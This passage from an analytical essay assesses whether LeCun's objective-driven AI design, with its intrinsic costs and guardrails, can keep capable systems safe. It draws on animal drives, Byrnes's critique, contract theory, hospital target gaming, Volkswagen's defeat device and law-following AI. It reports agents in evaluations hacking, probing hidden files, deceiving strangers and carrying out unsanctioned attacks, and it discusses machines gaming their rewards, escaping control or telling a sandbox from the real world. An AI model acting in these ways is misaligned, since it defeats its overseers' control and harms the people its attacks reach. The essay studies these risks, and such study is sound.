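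The agents' behaviour matches the thesis but gives it only limited support. These were hacking tests, in which gaining access to computers is nearly the task itself, so they can't show that many different goals lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI describes one agent that had to recreate a software package and instead exploited a flaw to copy the original, but one case is weak evidence. Neither organization's summary describes an agent that resisted being switched off, which was the first of Omohundro's predictions. An agent that minimized only its own cost would also have had little reason to abandon its own task for the group's.

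A learned habit could explain some of this better. OpenAI found that probing of hidden files and network settings increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced the probing. Like the models in the score-gaming experiments, the agents may have been repeating what had earned rewards before, rather than working out anew that access would be useful.

### What carries over to a planner

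If habit is the main explanation, the incidents are weak evidence about objective-driven AI, because a planner can choose an action it has never practised. If they happened because a capable system searches for whatever helps with its task, they are a warning about planners in particular. LeCun's own criticism of language models strengthens that warning. According to the description of Unsupervised Learning's May 2026 podcast interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he thinks language models can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. A system that could do both would find more ways to reach a hidden string, including through other people's computers.

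The experiments on Mythos 5 also provide the best argument for his design. The model could identify an attack as harmful to a real person, but this judgment often didn't affect its actions. In a Mode-2 planner, such a judgment would necessarily affect planning if a guardrail covered the harm. Training perception only to predict well could also help with the motivated reasoning, because training would then not reward perception for classifying the maintainer as a simulation.

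Someone would still have to write the guardrail, and a rule against injuring people wouldn't cover fake accounts or borrowed passwords. AISI's staff hadn't thought a ban on deceiving strangers was necessary until they saw such deception happen. The guardrail would also need a learned classifier to tell a real maintainer from a simulated one, in a test where many of the other people and machines are simulated.

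The question hardly arises for existing planners, because the main systems from Meta and AMI only move robots and can't, for example, create an online account. AISI now has 100 simulated scenarios for measuring unsanctioned attacks. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more of these attacks from that model than from two earlier OpenAI models. The same kind of test would suit an objective-driven system once one can work on a computer, and running it with and without the guardrail cost would show how much the guardrail reduces such attacks.

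## What innate drives in animals show

If an ordinary task can give a capable machine reasons to seek control, its objective has to include something that counts against doing so. LeCun (2022) proposes built-in drives like those evolution gave animals, and compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a small part of the mammalian brain that helps produce fear and other emotions. He expects his machines to have the equivalent of emotions, with pain and pleasure coming from the intrinsic cost and fear and elation from the critic's estimates of future outcomes. The evidence on how well built-in social drives work comes from animals, including people.

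### Submission, empathy and maternal instincts

On 12 August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said this because he thinks technology companies will fail to keep people dominant over submissive AI. He thinks much smarter systems will find ways round any control. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, Fortune (2025) reports.

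LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He considered submission to humans and empathy essential guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are near, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

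LeCun and Hinton disagree more than LeCun's answer suggested, because Hinton had just rejected the idea of submissive AI, which LeCun had defended. In an earlier tweet quoted by Futurism, LeCun wrote that evolution gave people hardwired drives "for dominance or submission" and that AI assistants would also have hardwired drives. He saw no reason to feel threatened by leading smarter machines, since political and business leaders often have staff smarter than themselves.

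A mother cares for her baby without obeying it. Suppose the owner tells the tea robot to take the short way across the rug, where the toddler is playing. A submissive robot would obey, but a maternal one would refuse, and it might also refuse to let the owner switch it off while the toddler is near the stove. A robot with both drives needs a rule for which takes priority. Nayebi orders the terms with deference first, whereas LeCun named submission and empathy together without ranking them.

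The simple rules are much easier to write than either drive. Engineers can express the kitchen-knife rule in terms of distance and arm speed, which a robot can measure. For empathy, the robot has to recognize what someone feels.

### The neurons behind parental care in mice

Parental care is a good test of whether a social drive can be built in, because researchers have found neurons that control it. In 2014, Wu, Dulac and colleagues studied the medial preoptic area of the mouse brain, a region that earlier work had linked to maternal behaviour in rats. They focused on neurons that produce the signalling molecule galanin. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* summarizes what they found:

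1. **Activity.** After mice had cared for pups, many of these neurons contained c-Fos, a protein that marks recent activity.
2. **Removal.** When the team destroyed the neurons, parental behaviour was severely impaired in both sexes.
3. **Stimulation.** When the team used light to activate the neurons in males that had never mated, the males stopped attacking pups.

The other two results show that the neurons help to cause parenting, whereas the activity alone could have been a by-product of it. A later study, *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, confirmed that activating the neurons can drive parental behaviour in male mice. It also found that the hormone prolactin excited 11 of the 13 neurons tested.

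A small, identifiable group of cells has a large effect on whether an animal cares for young or attacks them. This supports LeCun's proposal because the cells play a role similar to that of a separate cost module, which would determine what a planner aims for.

But an animal can have the module and not act on it. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* describes how virgin female mice carry stray pups back to the nest, while virgin males often attack them. After a male has mated and lived with a female, he retrieves pups too. The attacking males already had the galanin neurons, since stimulating those neurons stopped the attacks. Experience presumably changed how strongly the rest of the brain engaged them. In LeCun's design, the configurator's weights have a similar influence.

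Illness can also weaken the drive. *Gestational immune activation disrupts hypothalamic neurocircuits of maternal care behavior* reports that mouse mothers whose immune systems had been activated during pregnancy had less active galanin neurons than normal when they retrieved pups.

### What sets an instinct off

A mouse fetches a pup in response to the pup's chemical signals and ultrasonic calls, without assessing its welfare. Such cues work as long as they reliably accompany the thing that matters, and biologists have long known how to separate the two.

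In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz hatched greylag goslings that followed him instead of a goose, because he was the first large moving thing they saw. This early, lasting attachment is called imprinting. Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. The egg was a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural cue does.

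In both cases a person supplied the misleading cue. People are clever enough to make their own. Evolution favoured a taste for sugar because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but people now manufacture sweets. It favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but people now use contraception. They understand what evolution selected these desires for, but that knowledge doesn't make them want those outcomes. Greater intelligence therefore gave people more ways to satisfy these drives without serving their original functions, and it could do the same for a planner with a fixed drive.

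LeCun himself noted in his LinkedIn post that parental instincts also lead people and many animals to protect cute creatures of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat. The loose trigger is benign in this example, but it can also lead to harm. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggests that people recognize one another through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. A machine with similar detectors might spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears, or it might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria. He adds that people sometimes avoid empathizing with someone who is suffering because shutting the person out feels better.

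### Hibbard's happy faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a machine version of such a drive more than twenty years before LeCun's design. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he wanted to hardwire machines to value human happiness, which they would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. In a 2002 follow-up, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he expected machines to simulate human social interactions in detail to learn how to handle conflicts between people and other ambiguities about happiness. LeCun's critic would do something similar, since it can learn from imagined states.

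Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with this drive might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, since these could satisfy the recognizer more easily than happy people could. He also pointed to the US Army's failed experiments with neural networks.

Hibbard (2006) replied in a letter that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would also be able to build recognizers more accurate than any living person, and that tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool them.

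He was probably right about the pictures, since a recognizer good enough to surpass people would be unlikely to mistake a molecule for a face. But high accuracy on ordinary faces doesn't show that a recognizer will remain reliable when a strong optimizer searches for inputs it gets wrong, as KataGo's defeats showed.

Hibbard's answer also doesn't address a second problem. Even if the recognizer never makes a mistake about whether someone is smiling or sounds happy, the machine can still produce real smiles by means nobody wants. Hibbard's 2011 remedy for faked sensor readings doesn't help, because someone still has to specify which states of the world count as good.

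### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Steven Byrnes published the most detailed critique of LeCun's drives, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, in spring 2023. Byrnes works full-time on the safety of brain-like AI. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such AI will work and thinks the design might lead to kind, controllable machines. But he objects that LeCun describes the drives in a few phrases, and that a machine built from those phrases would probably be neither kind nor controllable.

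Three of the drives LeCun lists would give the machine reasons to escape control, through the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro described:

- **Hunger.** If a low battery is costly and people might not recharge it, the machine gains by talking them into it, or by getting itself to a place where it needs no permission.
- **Pain.** If people might damage the machine or fail to protect it, it gains by taking control of its own situation.
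- **Curiosity.** If people might not give it enough that is new, it gains by being free to look elsewhere.

Byrnes doubts that leaving these drives out would work, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also argues that treating the machine well wouldn't be enough. In his view, people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can still be good colleagues because they have other drives too, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. Sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind in return.

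This problem is more serious in more capable machines. A robot that plans only a few seconds ahead can't scheme to secure a charging point. Hunger is probably the safest of the three drives to keep, since designers could cap its cost at a low level and have the robot stop when the battery is empty. Curiosity is harder to cap, because LeCun relies on it to produce varied training data.

### A frozen judge of human joy

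Everything then depends on the social drives, such as empathy and a liking for praise, and LeCun says very little about how to build them. Byrnes fills in the missing steps with a guess:

1. Engineers record video and sound from the robot's sensors.
2. People score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions about company, interaction, joy, praise and pain.
3. Engineers combine the scores into a weighted average, with pain counting against the total.
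4. They train a neural network to predict that average for any new frame.
5. They freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Suppose the machine straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, so that in their delirium they thank it again and again. The last column of this table shows the scores that Byrnes thinks the network might output. The scores for an ordinary afternoon and the equal weights are invented for comparison.

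| What the network scores | Ordinary afternoon | Drugged people in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people | 5 | 10 |
| Joy in people nearby | 6 | 10 |
| Company of people | 8 | 10 |
| Praise | 1 | 10 |
| Pain (subtracted) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 40 |

LeCun's machine would subtract the total from its cost, so the beds would score more than twice as well as a pleasant afternoon. Byrnes says it doesn't follow that the machine would try to buy straps and heroin, just as he isn't trying to get heroin himself. But he expects some failure of this general kind.

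LeCun could add a rule against restraining or drugging people, but the planner would then choose the next-best way to produce joy and praise. The rule would help more if the drive for praise were weak and the robot's main task gave it plenty to do.

Byrnes argues that generalization can fail at two points. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the later intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the machine has tried. In both cases, the machine's own search makes errors more likely to matter. For example, a robot might notice that films of happy people lower its cost and start making its own. While adjusting the settings, it might find an odd visual texture that the network scores higher than any real scene. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching the film off. The experiments on learned scores suggest that the critic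 has the same weakness, which matters more once a machine can invent technology and has very unusual plans to choose from.

He considers two possible solutions. The first, a penalty on unfamiliar plans, might be a start, but in its obvious forms it would also stop the machine from learning and doing research. The second relies on interpreting the trained critic. If engineers could do this well enough, they could check directly whether the machine's plans matched their intentions, and wouldn't need a perfect intrinsic cost.

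### Pixels or an abstract state

A reader of the critique objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost is computed from the machine's abstract state, not from raw video. The objection is correct about the design, and it weakens the example of the film, because a good world model should represent a film of happy people differently from happy people in the room. It doesn't weaken the example of the people in the beds, who really are there and giving thanks.

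Byrnes accepted that the network's errors might become less severe, but not that they would vanish, and he thought the critic's problem would remain the same. He also thought labelling would get harder. Anyone can score a video frame that shows a person, but an abstract state also contains how the machine represents that person. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right score may depend on which of the two the state emphasizes, and labellers can't see that. Finally, the meaning of the state shifts as the world model keeps learning, but the network that scores it is frozen.

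Another reader proposed training separate networks to translate the machine's states into text that people could check. The same reader suggested that the world model's higher levels change slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps hardly at all over five years. This would keep the frozen network accurate for longer, but a household robot that can't form a new high-level concept for five years would be hard to sell. A third idea was for the machine to learn about human feelings by predicting unlabelled video. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict the next frame doesn't provide a way to find out how someone feels. Engineers would have to add a training step with labels, which would amount to training the original classifier.

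Byrnes wrote this critique before LeCun made guardrails a separate part of the cost in his July 2023 slides, and his argument is about drives that require judging human feelings. It hardly affects a rule about knives and arm speed, but it does apply to empathy, which LeCun made one of his two main guardrails two years later.

Byrnes also anticipates the defence that every part of a vision paper is sketchy. He compares the proposal to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that includes only a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should settle that question first, because otherwise they may learn how to build a powerful, indifferent machine years before they learn how to build a kind one. LeCun agrees that the work will take a long time, but he expects to improve safety alongside capability.

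### The search for a better drive

By December 2025, Byrnes was calling for a research field devoted to reward design. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that the reward is a tiny part of a learning system's code but has an enormous effect. Reversing the sign of the reward in a program that learns to win at the board game Othello makes it superb at losing instead. Yet a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He calls LeCun's treatment cursory and flawed, but one of the better ones, because most researchers in the area offer no proposal.

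He illustrates the difficulty with two penalties, one for lying and one for getting caught lying. In practice the first, which sounds sensible, is the same as the second, which sounds dangerous, because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie. LeCun's design has a slight advantage because it computes cost from the machine's own prediction of events, so a guardrail could in principle penalize a lie that no person would discover. But engineers would have to train the lie detector on examples of lies that people had already caught.

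Byrnes looks for the answer in the human brain. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, describes and endorses his view that a mostly hardwired "steering" system guides the brain's learning system by setting its goals. This resembles LeCun's split between trained modules and a fixed intrinsic cost. Byrnes places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem rather than the amygdala. The galanin neurons fit his account because they are in the medial preoptic area, which is part of the hypothalamus.

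His notes of July 2026 focus on two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend admires you. He would leave out two other drives, the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to provoke an enemy.

Sympathy alone would not be enough, because a machine that wanted only to maximize pleasure would put people on heroin drips even if it judged their feelings correctly. The drive for approval is supposed to counteract this, since in people it develops into pride, honesty and respect for what others want.

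Byrnes discusses at length, but doesn't settle, whether a desire for approval would restrain a very powerful machine. On the pessimistic side, he notes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, but a machine far more capable than people could be sure that nobody would catch it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it. On the optimistic side, he notes that people also act to keep a good opinion of themselves, or to live up to a religious figure or even a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this kind of pride gives no reason to seize power.

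In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to the 2025 essay, Byrnes treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some rewards lead to something other than ruthless behaviour. That is a fair reading of the biology, and LeCun's analogy can support no more than that. It falls short of promising safety by construction, because the same instincts coexist with cruelty and neglect, and because people grow up in human bodies among others of roughly equal power. Byrnes allows that kindness may depend on such an upbringing, which would be impractical to give a machine.

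The mouse experiments locate neurons that influence care, but they don't give engineers a cost function that would make a robot care about a toddler. LeCun has named empathy and submission but hasn't defined either in code. Byrnes has worked on the problem for years and still describes choosing a reward that leads to good motives as unsolved. He says that his latest ideas are "in great need of more scrutiny".

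## What laws and institutions show

We have no instructions for building kindness as evolution did, but laws are written down, and anyone can check how people responded to them. On one of the last slides of his Harvard lecture, LeCun proposes solving alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes. He compares the task to law-making, writing that people are already "very familiar with designing objectives for human and superhuman entities". By superhuman entities he presumably means companies, which he had also used as an example in his 2023 argument with Yudkowsky.

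The slide goes no further, but the comparison seems to work like this:

| Law | Objective-driven AI |
|---|---|
| A company that can do more than any one person | A planner that can do more than any one person |
| The company's profit | The task cost |
| A law with a fine for breaking it | A guardrail cost used as a soft penalty |
| An amendment | A new or changed guardrail term |
| A judge who decides what the law means in a new case | No counterpart |

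### How people fill the gaps in a contract

The lack of a judge is a serious problem if nobody can write rules that cover every case, and economists have long believed that nobody can. A contract is complete if it fixes what each side owes the other in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why real contracts fall short. The drafters can't think of everything, and each extra clause takes time and money. Some facts are impossible to prove in court. Sometimes it is wiser to leave a gap until more is known. The paper gives a parallel reason for each in the design of AI rewards, and concludes that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

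The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either, because courts and social norms fill the gap. A court might make the worker pay for the damage, the employer might fire them, other people would think badly of them, and they would probably feel ashamed.

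Designers can't simply copy that clause into the machine, because it changes with the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients and time is short, the worker should let the vase break, but perhaps not if the patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want the AI to predict whether people would judge an action wrongful and, if so, to count that as a loss.

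LeCun's cost function could include such a term, but the term would have to be learned and then updated as norms changed, so it couldn't be a hardwired guardrail.

The paper's second lesson is easier to apply. Teachers paid according to test scores teach to the test, so a fixed salary can be better even though scores are easy to measure. Similarly, if designers can't measure how careful a robot is around a toddler, they may do better to penalize the robot less for cold tea.

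### Tax returns, waiting lists and diesel engines

The Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for people with low earnings, grows with income up to a certain point. If it pays 40 cents per dollar earned up to $10,000, someone who earned $7,000 can gain $1,200, before other taxes, by reporting $10,000. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found that incomes on tax returns cluster around the point where the credit stops growing, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can account for this, so many of them may have changed the income they reported rather than how much they worked.

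Employees have less opportunity than self-employed people to underreport income because their employers report their wages. A robot's perception similarly supplies the estimates used to calculate a guardrail cost. It resembles the employer if engineers train it only to predict well. Training it to lower the guardrail cost makes it more like a self-employed person filling in a tax return, because it could lower the cost by underestimating danger.

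A rule can still work when people game its threshold. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) also found clear clustering among the self-employed in Norway, but estimated that taxes had so little effect on how much people worked that the economic loss was low.

English hospitals provide a more detailed record. From 2001 the government gave each health service organization a published star rating, based on about 50 targets, and managers with bad results risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, which allows a comparison. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected the results:

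| Target | Reported result | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
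| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England did by March 2003, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 organizations |

The 12-month limit is the clearest success. Misreporting at 3 of 41 organizations is too rare to explain such a large difference from the rest of the UK. LSE quotes Nicholas Timmins, who writes that there is "no doubt" the approach worked in England, where waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The emergency departments' figures are less reliable. Officially, 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real.

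The worst harm came from neglected follow-up care, which no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The theorem on omitted values would lead one to expect this kind of harm.

Bevan and Hood argue that how well targets work depends on the character of the people they govern. Some staff report their own failures, and others try honestly but don't volunteer bad news. A third group shares the government's aims but exploits loopholes, and a few people share none of the aims and hide what they do. The studies found gaming at 7% to 33% of organizations, so the targets may have worked partly because many staff wanted patients to do well anyway. A planner that only minimizes its cost will use any loophole it finds, unless the cost includes a penalty for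 doing so.

To reduce gaming, Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits, random inspections and withholding some details of the measurement until afterwards. Designers can't hide a guardrail cost from the planner that has to minimize it, but they could keep a second check that the planner can't access during its search, much as the patient survey checked the hospitals' own figures.

Volkswagen's engineers went further than the hospitals and cheated the test itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized official emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The first American models had passed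 their official tests and gone on sale about seven years earlier. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. LeCun's plan to test AI in sandboxes has the same weakness if a system can tell a sandbox from the real world and its objective favors behaving differently in the two.

### Fines and speed bumps

Guardrails have one advantage over law. Law mostly works by threatening consequences after the act, so its force depends on the chance of being caught. If dumping waste saves a company $10 million, the fine is $50 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is only $5 million, so dumping is profitable. A Mode-2 planner calculates the guardrail cost of every plan it considers before it acts, so it can't avoid that cost by escaping detection, although an error in the guardrail's inputs would have the same effect.

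*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's distinction between law and architecture. A law threatens punishment for an act, whereas architecture makes the act difficult. A speed bump, for example, slows cars even when no police officer is watching. By this distinction, a guardrail cost is closer to architecture than to law.

But a speed bump slows ambulances too. A judge can excuse an ambulance driver for speeding, or decide that an old fraud law covers a new kind of trick, while a guardrail applies as written. If a hard constraint kept hot liquid at least a metre from people, a robot holding a cup of tea couldn't step forward to catch a falling toddler.

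Companies are also easier to govern than the comparison suggests, because they act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how American law uses this. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve companies that keep breaking the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties, and courts or regulators can bar some offenders from running companies. Employees can refuse an order or report it. A planner has no directors or employees who fear prison. Enforcement also depends on the state being stronger than the companies it governs, so company law has never been tested on anything more powerful than the police.

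Lawmakers usually amend a law after it has failed. In 2019, LeCun proposed correcting an AI's objective in the same way, by adding terms once bad effects appeared. That takes time, and the Volkswagen case took years. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a forum post about LeCun's exchange with Yudkowsky, argues that LeCun's confidence in adaptation seems to rule out even an AI that pulls far ahead over months. The commenter puts the chance of an AI doing so at more than 10%.

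### Good AI as a police force

In the Harvard slides, LeCun also asks what happens if bad people get hold of powerful AI. He answers, "Their Evil AI will be taken down by the Good Guys' AI police."

He needs an answer because he insists in the same lecture that AI platforms must be open source, which lets anyone download and change them. In the slides, he proposes that developers share guardrail objectives for safety. This would help people who want good guardrails, but wouldn't stop others from deleting them. A separate, readable module may be easier to remove than safety training spread through a language model's parameters, since an attacker would know where to look.

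Police forces usually succeed when they have more resources than the criminals and when society can recover from the crimes they fail to prevent. AI police could meet both conditions for spam and fraud if law-abiding companies and governments control most of the computing power. They could not meet the second condition for an attack that has to succeed only once, such as one using an engineered pathogen, the example Bengio gave in his reply to a similar idea.

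The AI police would need their own guardrails, which would be unusually hard to write. A rule against breaking into other computers would protect most people from most systems, but a police system would need an exception. Someone would also have to command the AI police. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that obey every order would weaken this protection.

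### AI that obeys the law directly

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that AI agents, particularly those doing government work, should refuse illegal orders. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever this benefits its owner an "AI henchman". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a similar "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. In much the same way, a planner with a soft penalty weighs the penalty for crossing its guardrail against the benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the attitude that the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described, in which people use a rule as a standard for judging conduct, including their own.

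Unlike LeCun, they would not hardwire a few rules. Language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so an agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

| | Fixed guardrail cost | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A formula written by the designers | Existing laws in ordinary language |
| Interpretation in a new case | None, since the formula applies as written | The agent's own reading, with a lawyer's help if needed |
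| Who changes the rule | Whoever can edit the module | Legislatures and courts |
| Main weakness | Harms the formula leaves out | A mistaken or self-serving reading |

Some laws also depend on what the offender knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that designers could often ignore knowledge and intent and look only at the act. For example, an agent that never makes a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property will not break a law against doing so deliberately. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should follow and whether it may sometimes take a legal risk, but they give priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and basic injury law.

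*The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation by Hernandez Delgado (2025), describes legal compliance in this proposal as a "superordinate" objective, which would rank above the user's task, like the top term in Nayebi's ordering. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum version, objected that an AI following human preferences would already obey any law worth obeying in all circumstances. O'Keefe replied that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. His reply is most convincing if developers can't be sure that an AI has learned people's preferences correctly.

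An AI can understand a rule and still break it. Claude Mythos 5 could recognize an attack as harmful and out of scope, yet carried it out in simulations. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving it any power. The idea is still new. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) don't attempt to present a consensus.

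LeCun's planner could use such a legal judgment as a guardrail by having a language model check each predicted plan. The law's general duty to take reasonable care would cover dangers that the one-metre rule misses, such as the kitchen knife and the wet floor. But a trained model would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and the planner could find plans that this model wrongly accepts.
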